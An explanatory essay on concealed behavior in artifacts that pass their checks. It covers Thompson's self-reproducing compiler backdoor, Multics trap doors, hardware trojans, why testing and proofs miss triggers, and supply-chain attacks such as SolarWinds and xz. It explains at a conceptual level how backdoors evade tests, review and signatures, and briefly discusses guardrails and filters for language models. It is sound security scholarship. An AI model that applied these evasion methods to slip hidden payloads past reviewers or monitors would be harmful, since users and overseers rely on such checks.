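# Compiler backdoors, hardware trojans and underhanded code: hidden behavior in artifacts that pass their checks

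## What a functional check covers and what it leaves open

In computer security, hidden behavior is something a program or chip does because its maker deliberately built it in without the knowledge of the people who accepted the product. The product usually works, and it passes its tests, sometimes for years, because the hidden part stays idle until a rare input or moment triggers it.

The best-known example is a compiler, a program that translates the text programmers write into instructions a computer can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler he had altered. It translated ordinary programs correctly, but when it compiled the Unix login command, it produced a program that accepted each user's real password and also one password that Thompson knew, so that he could log in as anyone. A tester could compile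 thousands of other programs with it and find no errors. Testing the login program itself would reveal the extra password only if the tester happened to guess it, since real passwords would work and other wrong ones would fail.

The *artifact* is the finished thing that changes hands, whether a program, a compiler, a chip design or a chip. Its *maker* is whoever or whatever produced it. Its *specification* states what it should do, and a *functional check* is a test or proof that it does. People write and review *source code*, which a compiler turns into an *executable*, the machine instructions that run. Similarly, engineers describe a chip's circuit in text, design software turns the text into a *layout* (a geometric drawing of the wires and transistors), and a factory makes the chip from the layout.

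Concealed behavior has two parts. Wheeler's dissertation on subverted compilers, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), calls the condition under which the malicious event happens the *trigger* and the code that carries it out the *payload*. Both can be small. In one case Wheeler describes, Roger Duronio, a system administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, planted a few lines of C that compared the clock with a date, March 4, 2002, and on that date ran a command to erase everything. Over 1,000 of the firm's 1,500 networked computers began deleting files. In a circuit, the trigger can be a single logic gate that outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, and the payload can be one more gate that then corrupts a signal (Jain, Zhou and Guin, *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, 2021).

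### Why random tests miss triggers

If the trigger is one particular *k*-bit value and a tester feeds the artifact *N* random values, each has a 1/2^k chance of matching the trigger. The chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − 1/2^k)^N. While *N* is much smaller than 2^k, this is very nearly *N*/2^k, so each additional bit in the trigger halves the chance.

| Trigger length | Possible values | Average wait at a billion tests a second | Chance of a hit within a year |
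|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10^9 | 4.3 seconds | practically certain |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10^14 | 3.3 days | practically certain |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years | 0.17% |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^22 years | about 1 in 10^22 |

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception when a function has finitely many inputs, because trying all of them proves it correct. As the table shows, this is practical only for small inputs. At a billion tests a second, completely testing a function of one 32-bit number takes about four seconds, while testing a function of two such numbers takes 585 years.

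A 128-bit trigger can be simple. *Tamper Evident Microprocessors* (Waksman and Sethumadhavan, 2010) describes a processor backdoor that activates when a program stores one specific value at one specific address, which on a 64-bit machine is one of 2^128 possible pairs. The paper also describes a 40-bit counter that activates a backdoor after the chip has run for about 18 minutes at a billion cycles a second. Random tests of a chip design typically last no longer than millions of cycles, or a few thousandths of a second of real operation. If the counter restarts with every test, it never reaches its limit, however many tests the team runs, so the formula does not apply.

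The *k* in the formula depends on how the tester draws the tests, and a good choice can help a great deal. Versions of the database InterBase that Borland released from 1994 to 2001 contained a built-in account with full privileges, the user name "politically" and the password "correct". There are about 3 × 10^25 pairs of lowercase strings of those lengths, so a tester who tried a billion random pairs a second for a year would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the right one. But both strings are English words, and trying every pair from a dictionary of 100,000 words takes 10^10 attempts, or ten seconds at the same speed.

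Chip testers use the same fact by steering their tests towards rare events inside the circuit. If test program *i* sets off a given trigger with probability *p_i*, the chance that at least one program does so is 1 − ∏(1 − *p_i*), and good steering raises the *p_i*. *COVERT* (2026) describes such an experiment on an openly published processor design, the OpenRISC Marocchino. The tests set off about 60% of the planted multi-step triggers in the unit that fetches instructions and nearly all of those in the units that decode instructions and do arithmetic. Some of these triggers combined events with a joint probability as low as 4.6 × 10^−16. The researchers built the triggers from events that occur in a processor anyway, within a range of rarity they considered realistic. There is less reason to expect similar results when a maker picks an arbitrary 64-bit value as the trigger, because that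 choice is not restricted in this way.

This arithmetic assumes that the maker chose the trigger without knowing the tests, which is often false. Jain and colleagues note that the factory that manufactures a chip usually also runs the manufacturing tests, so a dishonest factory can choose a trigger that those tests have no chance of setting off. Similarly, Wheeler notes that an attacker can run the tools that scan source code for suspicious patterns and keep revising the code until they raise no alarm. Even accidental bugs, which nobody tries to hide, can survive heavy testing. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) cites a one-line division by zero in Suricata, a program that watches networks for intruders. The bug survived years of fuzzing, which is automatic testing with huge numbers of generated inputs, until someone found it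 by reading the code.

### Three relations that can fail separately

Reading covers inputs that no test reaches. A reviewer who sees a line that compares the password with a fixed string does not have to guess the string. InterBase shows the difference: the account went unnoticed for some six years of use, then Borland released the source code in July 2000, and outside developers found it in less than six months. (Jim Starkey, who had launched InterBase and left before the account appeared, thought that its purpose was to let one part of the database talk to another, and not malicious. Wheeler remarks that it had the hallmarks of a malicious backdoor all the same.)

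But a review is about the text, and the user runs the artifact. So a person who accepts an artifact because it passed its tests and because somebody reviewed its source relies on three relations at once:

- The artifact *meets its specification* on the cases that somebody tried.
- The artifact *corresponds* to the text or drawing that the reviewers read. In Wheeler's definition, an executable corresponds to source code if and only if it always behaves as the source specifies, provided that the machine underneath behaves correctly.
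- The text *means what the reviewer thinks* it means.

Each can fail while the other two hold. For example, a payroll program might round every amount down where the specification asks for rounding to the nearest cent. The reviewer may understand the line and the compiler may translate it faithfully, but the program is still wrong, and the first test with an amount that should round up exposes the error. Functional checks are good at catching ordinary defects like this.

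Thompson's backdoor broke the correspondence between the login program's source and its executable, while leaving the specification tests and the review intact. The source was clean and the reviewer understood it, but the executable did something else. An attacker can break the same correspondence by swapping the finished executable or tampering with the tools that build it. A factory can break the correspondence between a chip and its layout by adding a few gates to the layout it received. This is one way to make a hardware trojan, a deliberate and concealed change to a chip.

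Underhanded code is source code that misbehaves on purpose but looks correct, so a reader misunderstands what it does. In 2003 somebody tried to slip two lines into the Linux kernel that used "=" where a reader would expect "==". In C, "==" compares two values, while "=" overwrites the first with the second. A faithful compiler translates such a backdoor exactly as written, so comparing the executable with its source would find nothing wrong.

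A defense for one relation therefore does little to protect the others. More tests do not show that an executable matches its source, and a perfect match between the two does not help a reviewer who has misread the source.

### What a proof adds, and its trusted base

A mathematical proof about a program removes the problem of untried inputs. Slides from Lean (2026), the project behind a programming language and proof checker of that name, describe an AI system that converted zlib, a widely used C compression library, into Lean. The converted version passed zlib's test suite, and the AI system then proved that, for every sequence of bytes and every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original, provided that the caller allows enough room for the output. Because the theorem covers every input, no trigger, however long, can make the verified functions return the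 wrong bytes.

The theorem leaves open everything outside its statement, including running time, memory use and the code around the compressor. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* (2026) describes an attack with a fuzzer and an AI model on lean-zip, a compression library with Lean proofs of this kind. The attackers had a hard time but found two bugs. One was in the module that opens ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. The module read a size from the file header and reserved that much memory without checking the number. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that Lean programs need in order to run. The post also cites tests published in 2011 that found bugs in the unproved front end of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, but none in its proved optimization stages.

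The runtime belongs to the *trusted base*, the parts that a check relies on but does not verify. For a compiled Lean program, this includes the kernel (the small program that verifies each step of a proof), the runtime, the C compiler that turns Lean's output into machine instructions, and the processor. A compiler like Thompson's could therefore add a payload to a proved program, and the proof would stay valid. The proof checker can also have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a short bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

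The usual protection against a faulty kernel is to keep the trusted base small and to duplicate it. Lean's kernel has several independent reimplementations, some in Rust and one in Lean itself, so a mistake in one may not be repeated in the others. Neither measure helps if a property was never stated as a theorem.

Tests also have a trusted base: the test software, the operating system and the chip that everything runs on. This is easier to forget with tests because they feel like direct observation.

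### Why no general procedure finds hidden behavior

No tool can check every program for a payload that could ever fire and always finish with the right answer. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. If a question about what programs do when they run has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will release a hidden payload, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. If a procedure D always answered that question correctly, a program G could run D on G itself and do the opposite, looping forever if D's answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". D would then be wrong about G, so no such D exists. For any program M, we can write a new program that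 runs M and releases the payload only if M finishes. A perfect payload detector applied to the new program would therefore determine whether M stops, so it cannot exist either.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it, so at present nobody can tell whether the program is harmless. A reviewer could understand every line and still not know, and the program did nothing forbidden in test runs of up to a million steps. If a program does misbehave, running it for long enough will show it, but no procedure can confirm every program that never misbehaves.

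The theorem rules out a single procedure that can check every program, but people regularly check particular programs, with some labor. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) explains that no proof tool can be fully automatic for all programs, so the user has to help, typically by supplying a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Loop invariants are hard for non-experts to write.

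Exact checks of narrower questions are still possible. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a language model that can produce any text, an output filter can exactly enforce a list of banned phrases but not a ban on programs that would do harm if someone ran them. A monitor that can see and stop every action of a running program can exactly enforce a ban on particular actions.

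Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases are adversarial and rare among programs drawn at random. This helps someone checking honest work, but much less when the maker may be the adversary. A time limit removes the impossibility in principle, since a checker can run the program for the whole allotted time and watch. But he proves that any checker that is always right must spend nearly the full limit on some program. Each such run also covers only one input, so the limits in the table of trigger lengths still apply.

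A more practical approach is to have the maker prove that the program is harmless. Checking a finished proof always takes a finite number of steps, even when finding one might take forever, so a buyer can ask for a proof with each program and reject any program that comes without one. The buyer will also reject some harmless programs, possibly including the one that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.

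## The compiler backdoor that copies itself

Thompson took the idea for his compiler from a security study published ten years before his lecture. In the early 1970s the US Air Force was considering Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer, for a Pentagon data center where some users held Secret clearances and others Top Secret. Two of its officers managed to break in. In their report, *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), they also considered how an intruder could keep access after the maintainers fixed the bugs that had let him in. Their answer was a *trap door*, hidden code that gives its author a way back.

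Karger and Schell planted a trap door in Multics by changing the executable of a routine in the system's core, without touching its source. A caller who supplied the right 72-bit value could then read or change any word in the core's memory. No tester would hit that value by chance, and reading the source would not reveal the change. But recompiling the routine would remove the trap door, because the compiler would write new instructions from the clean source. Karger and Schell had first put it in a routine that the maintainers were about to modify and recompile, so they had to move it to another.

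A careful customer could therefore recompile the whole system regularly. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell, which supplied Multics, to deliver the source code for this purpose, as Karger and Schell recalled in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). But their 1974 report had already described a trap door that would survive recompilation. Most of the Multics core was written in the language PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An intruder could alter the compiler's executable so that it added a trap door whenever it compiled part of the core, and copied the alteration into the new compiler whenever it compiled the compiler's source code.

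Karger and Schell estimated that this would take perhaps five times the effort in their table of costs. The table totals 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time, so the estimate is at most about 1,300 hours and $8,000. They added that a foreign agent would consider several hundred times their own costs nominal.

In the lecture, Thompson credited an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers for the reference. Karger and Schell gave him a copy of their report after the lecture appeared in print, and he corrected the citation in a 1989 reprint. Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix with Thompson, had already credited a report on Multics vulnerabilities with the idea in *Joy of reproduction* (1982), a message to an online discussion group about C. He added that he knew of nobody else who had gone to the "considerable labor" of building a working example.

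### A program that prints itself

Thompson explains his backdoor in three stages. The first, which seems unrelated to security, is to write a program that outputs an exact copy of its own source code. Simply putting the text in a print command fails because the program must contain both the text and the command, so it is always longer than its output.

The solution is to use the same text twice, once as instructions and once as data. This works in English too:

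> Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Somebody who follows this instruction writes out exactly the same line. The C program in Thompson's lecture has the same structure. It begins with a long list of numbers that encode the characters of the rest of the program. When it runs, it prints the list as numbers and then prints it again as ordinary text, which supplies the rest. (Strictly, as he notes, the output is a self-reproducing program and not quite a copy of the one that printed it.)

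Thompson relied on two properties of self-reproducing programs. Another program can easily write them, and they can carry any amount of extra material, which they reproduce along with themselves. If we put "Feed the cat." at the start of both halves of the English instruction, the instruction still reproduces itself exactly, and everyone who follows a copy also feeds the cat. In the backdoor, the extra material is the code that attacks the login program.

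### A value that is only in the executable

The second stage concerns a compiler that compiles itself. C programmers write a line break in text as \n, and the compiler has to turn those two characters into 10, the number that stands for a line break. The C compiler is itself a C program, and its source handles \n with a line that amounts to "if the character after the backslash is n, return '\n'". That definition is circular, but it works because the executable that compiles the line already contains the number 10 and copies it into the new executable.

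Thompson then supposes that we want to add \v, which stands for a vertical tab. If we write the corresponding line with '\v', the current compiler rejects it, because it has no value for \v yet. So we proceed in steps:

1. We look up the vertical tab in a table of character codes, find that it is 11, and write "return 11" in the compiler's source.
2. We compile this source with the old compiler and install the result.
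3. We change the source to "return '\v'", which the new compiler accepts, and compile again.

After this, the number 11 appears nowhere in the compiler's source, but each executable passes it on to the next. Thompson calls this the closest thing to a "learning" program he has seen, since somebody has to supply the value only once.

The example is harmless, but it shows that the source alone does not determine what the compiler does. Suppose somebody had typed 12 by mistake in step 1 and then carried out step 3. Every later compiler would translate \v into the wrong character, and nobody could find the reason by reading the source.

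### One full cycle

In the third stage, Thompson adds two patterns to the compiler. When its input matches the *login pattern*, the compiler produces a login program that accepts an extra password. Anybody who read the compiler's source would notice this code, so he adds a *compiler pattern*, which matches the source of the C compiler and makes the compiler insert the code for both patterns into its output. He can then delete both patterns from the source.

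The table follows one cycle. The source of the login program is clean throughout.

| Step | Compiler's source | Compiler's installed executable | Login executable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | clean | clean | clean |
| 1. The attacker adds both patterns to the source and compiles it with the clean compiler | contains both patterns | clean (the new executable, not yet installed, contains both patterns) | clean |
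| 2. The attacker installs the new executable and restores the old source | clean | contains both patterns | clean |
| 3. Somebody recompiles the compiler from its clean source and installs it | clean | contains both patterns | clean |
| 4. Somebody recompiles the login program from its clean source | clean | contains both patterns | accepts the extra password |

Only step 3 needs a self-reproducing program. The installed compiler must turn source that contains neither pattern into an executable that contains both. It must therefore carry the code for the patterns as data, and the new executable must carry the same data to repeat the process next time. With the login pattern alone, step 3 would produce a clean compiler, and every login program compiled with it would be clean too.

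The backdoor appears in source code only during step 1, and a careful attacker does that step on his own machine. From step 2 on, somebody could review the source code of the compiler and the login program line by line and recompile both without finding anything. The triggers are the source code of these two programs, which would not look suspicious to somebody testing the compiler.

### Running the original code

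For almost forty years the public had only the lecture's outline. In March 2023 Thompson said at a Linux conference that he had been waiting all that time for someone to ask whether he still had the code. That September Russ Cox, who worked on the Go programming language, watched the recording and asked him. Thompson sent a file named nih.a, short for "not invented here". *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) describes running the code on an emulator of an early version of Unix.

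The backdoor is 99 lines of C plus a 20-line script that prepares the self-reproducing part. Karger and Schell had expected a compiler trap door to be significantly more complex than their other trap doors, because it would require detailed knowledge of the compiler's design. Thompson avoided needing most of that knowledge by changing the source text. His code examines each line of a source file as the early stage of the compiler reads it. When it finds the line of the login program that encrypts the typed password, it appends a few C statements that also accept the password "codenih". The rest of the compiler then translates the altered text as ordinary C.

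The compiler pattern works in the same way but needs several lines. The code first looks for one distinctive line of the compiler's source, then for the loop that reads the input. Cox explains that other programs might also contain the line that starts the loop, so that line is not enough by itself. The backdoor inserts a call to itself at the loop and appends its own full source text at the end of the file. C programmers could also ask the compiler to print the prepared text instead of translating it. Thompson's code does nothing in that mode, because the printed text would have exposed the additions.

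Cox then went through the cycle and recorded the size of each executable:

- The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes, and when it compiled its own source the result was again 10,724 bytes.
- The backdoored compiler was 12,918 bytes. When it compiled the same clean source, the result was also 12,918 bytes.
- This copy differed from its parent in six bytes, because the compiler stored the name of the source file in the executable and Cox had used two different names. After one more round, parent and copy were identical.
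- He installed the backdoored compiler, recompiled the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih".

An administrator who suspected this compiler might review its source, recompile it with the installed compiler, and compare the result with the installed file. Because the compiler reproduces itself exactly, the files would match bit for bit, and the administrator would conclude that the installed compiler came from the reviewed source. The match proves very little, because the suspect compiler produced both files. Comparing the installed file with a copy from a clean machine would have exposed the backdoor immediately, since it made the file a fifth larger.

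Cox also dated the code. The timestamps in the archive are from June 19, 1975, and he found a second copy of the same files, dated two weeks later, on a tape that Ritchie gave to a Unix archive in 1997. The code cannot be much older than June 1974, because the backdoor could not have copied itself in the version of Unix released that month. The backdoor sits in a stage of the compiler that at the time processed only files beginning with the character "#", and the compiler's own source in that version did not begin with it.

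Cox also wrote a version for the modern Go compiler to show that the attack does not depend on 1970s software. He removed his changes from the source, confirmed with version control that it was clean, and recompiled the compiler from it. The new compiler still turned a program that should print "hello, world" into one that printed something else.

### What happened at Bell Labs

Somebody else did use the backdoored compiler, though the lecture does not mention it. In his 1982 message Ritchie wrote that "we" had installed it on another system at Bell Labs, where it lasted several months. In 2023 Thompson said that he had got somebody to "steal" it in a controlled way, then watched to see whether they found the backdoor.

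The people who took the compiler belonged to the PWB (Programmer's Workbench) group, which developed a version of Unix for programmers inside the company. In *Thompson trojan put into practice*, McIlroy (2021), a former colleague of Thompson, recalls that a vigilant person in the group noticed an experimental compiler on the research machine and took it, probably to see what was new. He adds that the group was not looking for hidden code. Cox concludes from the many published accounts that the backdoor eventually reached PWB's login program as well.

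PWB's copy had a bug, however. Thompson told Cox that it added a zero byte to the backdoor's text each time the compiler compiled itself. C uses a zero byte to mark the end of text, and Cox guesses that the faulty version copied the old marker as part of the text and then added a new one. Executables on that system had to have an even number of bytes, so he calculates that the file would have grown by two bytes at every second compilation. Somebody at PWB noticed the growth, which should not happen when a compiler compiles unchanged source.

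The accounts agree that PWB ended up with a clean compiler and that the backdoor spread no further, but they disagree about much else:

- *Which group it was.* An entry titled *“Unix Support Group” event*, in a list of attacks from the software foundation CNCF, names the Unix Support Group and cites secondary sources. Cox compared the tellings and concluded that it was PWB, which is also what McIlroy remembers.
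- *How it ended.* According to Ritchie, somebody copied a clean executable of the affected compiler stage from another system. Online notes titled *trusting trust* report that somebody debugged the compiler and rebuilt it from assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions, and broke the chain by accident.
- *Whether PWB understood what it had found.* McIlroy praises the group because "they found the horse" without looking for it. Thompson's version is that they broke it because of "some technical effect" and never found out what it was.

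Ritchie's account of the ending deserves the most weight. He took part in the episode and wrote about it some seven years afterwards, while Thompson and McIlroy were recalling events from more than forty years earlier, and the notes are second-hand. There is less evidence to settle the disagreement between Thompson and McIlroy. John Mashey, who was at PWB, has said that he later overheard Thompson discussing the backdoor with a colleague, so at least one member of the group learned what it was. The others may have removed it without ever knowing, because replacing a compiler that keeps growing with a working copy from another machine is sensible and doesn't require a diagnosis.

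PWB noticed a mistake in the copying, so the popular story that nobody noticed anything is wrong. But nobody discovers the extra password in any of these accounts. The version that Thompson sent to Cox does not have the bug and does not grow, so with that version PWB would not have had the clue that led it to the problem.

Something similar had happened with Multics. Karger and Schell put a second, harmless change into the system, and Honeywell unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon. Altering a single instruction would have turned it into a working trap door. Their 1974 report contained a hint about the change, but maintainers found it only about a year later, during an intensive security audit at General Motors, because it returned an odd error code. In both cases, people found the change by following up a small malfunction that a more careful attacker could have avoided.

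The backdoor is rumored to have left Bell Labs. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, cites two reports that the altered login program reached the research company BBN and that somebody logged in there under the name "kt". Thompson denies it, and Cox points out that the backdoor accepts an extra password only for accounts that already exist, so it would not have let anyone in under a new name. Ritchie had promised in 1982 that no distributed version of Unix ever contained the backdoor.

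### How far the lecture's moral holds

Thompson's moral is that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He adds that no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect people from using untrusted code.

Neither reviewing the source code nor proving things about it can reveal this backdoor. Recompiling with the suspect compiler and comparing the result with the installed file does not help either, because the compiler copies the backdoor into the result.

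Thompson also points out that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler (which turns assembly language into machine instructions), a loader (which places a program in memory to run), or even a processor's microcode. He expected such bugs to become harder to detect the lower the level of the program containing them. Reading the executable instead of the source may not reveal the attack either, because people read machine instructions through a disassembler, a program that displays them in readable form. Course notes from NYU remark that whether the attack would be visible there depends on whether the disassembler was also bugged.

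But the moral does not follow for every kind of check, because the attack depends on conditions that a defender can change.

The attack depends most on every compiler in use descending from the infected one. The backdoor survives because each compiler executable produces the next. Once somebody installs a compiler from outside this line, the copying stops, and the attacker has to get in again. In Ritchie's account, this is all that PWB did. Copying a compiler from another machine would not have helped if that machine had the same infected compiler, so the defense depends on how independent the other source is. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling relies on the same fact, using a second compiler to check the first.

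Some projects avoid the closed loop by design. According to Cox, nobody needs the current Go compiler to build the current Go compiler. Version 1.4, a C program, can compile version 1.5, which can compile 1.6, and so on, so anyone can repeat the whole sequence from the published source. He concludes that a backdoor that exists only in an executable cannot persist through the sequence. This is true of the Go compilers, but the C compiler that builds version 1.4 must still be trusted.

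The backdoor also survives only while its patterns match the source, which programmers keep revising. Thompson's code recognizes the compiler by a few exact lines. If a programmer rewrites them, the next compiler executable lacks the backdoor, and recompiling won't restore it because the source doesn't contain it. Suppose, for illustration, that each release independently has a 5% chance of altering a matched line. The chance that the backdoor survives *n* releases is then 0.95^*n*, which is 36% after 20 releases and 8% after 50.

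A change that disables the backdoor might also expose it. The backdoor inserts the call to itself at one line and arranges to append its own text at a later one. If a programmer changed only the later line, the build would probably stop with an error about a missing function named "codenih", a name that appears nowhere in the source.

A broader pattern would survive more revisions, but it could also match unrelated programs and break them, which would attract attention. This is why Thompson's code ignores the generic loop until it has seen the distinctive line. Ideally, the backdoor would recognize the compiler by what it does, however programmers rewrite it. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect recognizer of compilers, just as it rules out a perfect detector of hidden payloads. But the pattern only has to survive the revisions that programmers actually make, and some lines of a program may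 stay the same for decades. An attacker who still has access can also update the pattern before a revision, although each visit is another chance to get caught.

The first sentence of the moral is too strong for a different reason. Hardly anybody can write all their own software, and even somebody who did would need a compiler and a processor. Wheeler argues that trusting other people is unavoidable. The real problem, he argues, was that users had no practical way to verify independently that an executable corresponds to its source. On this reading, Thompson showed that a compiler cannot be used to verify itself, but other evidence, such as a clean copy from elsewhere, can still count for or against it.

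An attacker rarely needs a backdoor that copies itself. Cox observes that even when source code is available, almost nobody checks that the executables they receive match it. While that remains true, an attacker can just tamper with a finished program or a build tool, because almost nobody will remove the change by recompiling.

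## Tampered build tools in real attacks

A *build* is the process that turns source code into the program a customer installs. A *linker* joins the compiler's output with libraries into one executable, scripts control the order of the steps, and someone signs and publishes the finished program. Attackers have tampered with almost all of these stages, usually with simpler methods than Thompson's.

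### Libraries that go into every program

Delphi is a programming environment for Windows. Parts of its standard library come as compiled units, files that Delphi has already translated and only needs to link. In August 2009 the antivirus company Kaspersky (2009) reported a virus, Induc, that spread through one of these units, SysConst, which practically every Delphi project uses.

When an infected program started, it looked for Delphi versions 4 to 7 on the computer. If it found one, it copied the source of SysConst, added the virus's code to the copy, compiled it, put the result in the library, and deleted the altered source. After that, every program the developer compiled contained the virus.

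The first version did nothing except spread. Developers could not find it by reviewing their own source, because it came in from the library during linking. The infected programs still worked, and infected versions of the popular messenger QIP reached the public. *Check your Delphi’s installation* (2009), a post by the makers of the debugging tool EurekaLog, reports that Symantec examined a sample and replied that it contained no malicious code.

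The virus had a bug that crashed infected programs with "runtime error 3" on machines where the Windows settings still pointed to a removed or upgraded Delphi installation. People asked about the error on a Russian programming forum, and a few of them noticed that a certain program modified Delphi each time it ran. The post's author then took the code apart. He thought the virus had been around for a few years but gave no reason. Prince (2009), in *Security Researchers Find Virus Targeting Delphi Programs*, reports that the security company Sophos had received more than 3,000 different infected programs by August 19, which is somewhat better evidence that the virus had been active for some time.

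The virus was harmless at first, but a version from August 2011 downloaded other malware, including a password stealer (Lipovský, *Win32/Induc.C*, 2011). This version also restored the library's source file after compiling the altered copy, so a developer who opened the file would see only the original text.

XcodeGhost (2015) put its code into apps in a similar way but did not spread by itself. Xcode is Apple's official tool for building iPhone apps. The installer was nearly 3 GB, and downloads from Apple's servers were sometimes very slow in China, so some developers got it elsewhere. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* traced links on Chinese developer forums to copies on Baidu's file-sharing service. All the copies of versions 6.1 to 6.4 contained an extra file with the same name as a standard Apple component, in a folder that Xcode searches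 when it links an app. Xcode therefore added the attacker's code to the apps it built.

At least two infected apps passed Apple's review and entered the App Store, and Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* later reported more than 39, including versions of WeChat. According to the first analysis, the review missed them because the added code was not especially harmful compared with other iPhone malware. It collected the app's name, the device's type, the language and similar details, and sent them to a server. The later analysis also describes remote-control functions that an attacker could use for phishing. Chinese developers made the problem public in September 2015, about six months after the links had appeared. Checking Apple's digital signature on the altered Xcode would have revealed the added files.

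### A linker that attacked only chosen programs

A digital signature on a finished program shows that nobody has changed the file since the company signed it. If an attacker tampered with the program earlier, for example through the tools that built it, the company signs the tampered file.

*Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes both this attack and a different one, apparently by the same group. The better-known victim was ASUS, whose update program carried a backdoor with valid ASUS signatures. The attackers took an ASUS executable from 2015, overwrote part of it, and signed it with certificates they had either copied or used on an ASUS machine, rather than tampering with a build.

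While searching for similar malware, Kaspersky found infected programs with valid signatures from three other companies in Asia, including the makers of the video games PointBlank and Infestation. In these programs, the attackers' code sat at the beginning of the compiled program, as if it had been part of the project. An altered copy of the linker in Microsoft's Visual Studio had put it there. When the linker tried to open a common C++ library while building a program with one particular file name, an extra module gave it a malicious library instead. All other programs came out clean, so testing the linker on a small sample program would not have exposed it.

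The hidden code in the games sent details of the computer to a server and could download and run other programs. It did nothing if monitoring software was running or if the system language was Russian or Simplified Chinese. Tripwire reports that Kaspersky recorded 92,000 computers running the infected games. The games dated from the end of 2018, and the security company ESET made the case public in March 2019. Kaspersky could not determine whether a developer had installed the altered Visual Studio or the attackers had put it on a machine they already controlled.

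### Changing the source for the length of a build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that many large companies and US government agencies used to manage their networks. According to the company's account, which Krebs on Security (2021) summarizes, attackers entered its development systems on September 4, 2019, and soon began testing whether they could insert code into Orion.

SolarWinds hired the firm CrowdStrike, whose analysis *SUNSPOT* describes the tool the attackers used. Sunspot, which dates from February 2020, checked once a second whether Microsoft's build program was running on the server. If the program was building Orion, Sunspot replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor called Sunburst, then restored the original after the build finished. Anyone who reviewed the files on the server before or after the build would have read clean source code.

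Most of Sunspot's complexity served to avoid build errors, which developers would have investigated. Before replacing the file, Sunspot computed its fingerprint and continued only if it was exactly the version the attackers expected. Any edit to the file by a SolarWinds programmer would have stopped the attack until the attackers updated their tool, whereas Thompson's backdoor needed only a few lines to stay the same. The attackers could accept this because they still had access to the server. They also surrounded their code with instructions that suppress compiler warnings, and gave themselves a way to stop Sunspot without interrupting a replacement.

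Customers installed the backdoored software as an ordinary update. SecurityWeek reported that only a few hundred of them then received further attack tools, so the attackers never followed up on most installations. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network, about ten months after the attackers built Sunspot and fifteen months after they first got into SolarWinds.

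### xz Utils: a release that differed from its repository

The attacker in the xz case gained access by becoming a maintainer of the project. xz Utils is a free compression program with a library, liblzma, that many other programs use. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him a harmless first patch in October 2021 and then did useful work on the project for more than two years. In 2022 two other people, whose email addresses appear nowhere else, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to accept a new maintainer. Jia Tan could change the project's files directly by the end of that year and began building its releases in March 2023.

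Like many projects, xz published its source in two forms. The *repository* is a public record of every change to every file. A *release archive* is a single compressed file containing the source of one version, and Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora build their packages from it. The two usually differ a little because developers of complex Unix software add build scripts that they keep only in the archive, so a reviewer would have expected extra files there.

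The attacker split the backdoor between the two. On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added some binary files to the repository's folder of test data. Compression software needs damaged and unusual files to test its error handling, and a note in the folder, much older than the attack, explained that people had made many of them by hand and that they had no other source. So nobody had a readable version to review. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, whose archive contained an altered build script. Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) follows what happened when somebody built a package from it:

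1. The altered script searched the source folder for a file containing a certain marker, and found one of the new test files.
2. It reversed a simple swap of byte values that made the file look damaged, decompressed the file, and ran the short script inside.
3. That script extracted a longer one from pieces of another test file.
4. The longer script checked that the build was for a Debian or Red Hat style package on 64-bit Linux, with the usual compiler and linker. In any other case it stopped. Otherwise it changed the build instructions so that the linker added a ready-made piece of machine code to liblzma.

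That code ended up in OpenSSH, which most Linux servers use for remote logins. OpenSSH does not itself need liblzma, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to work with a system component that does. When OpenSSH started, the hidden code replaced a function that checks login keys. Anyone who connected with the right certificate could run commands on the machine without logging in.

The backdoor passed several checks. A reviewer of the repository would have found unused test files. According to Collin's statement, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), these files were harmless without the script that started the process, which was never in the repository. The archive's signature was valid because Jia Tan, a maintainer, had signed it. The changes to the build script looked routine, with a new version number, a current copyright year and a few obscure lines.

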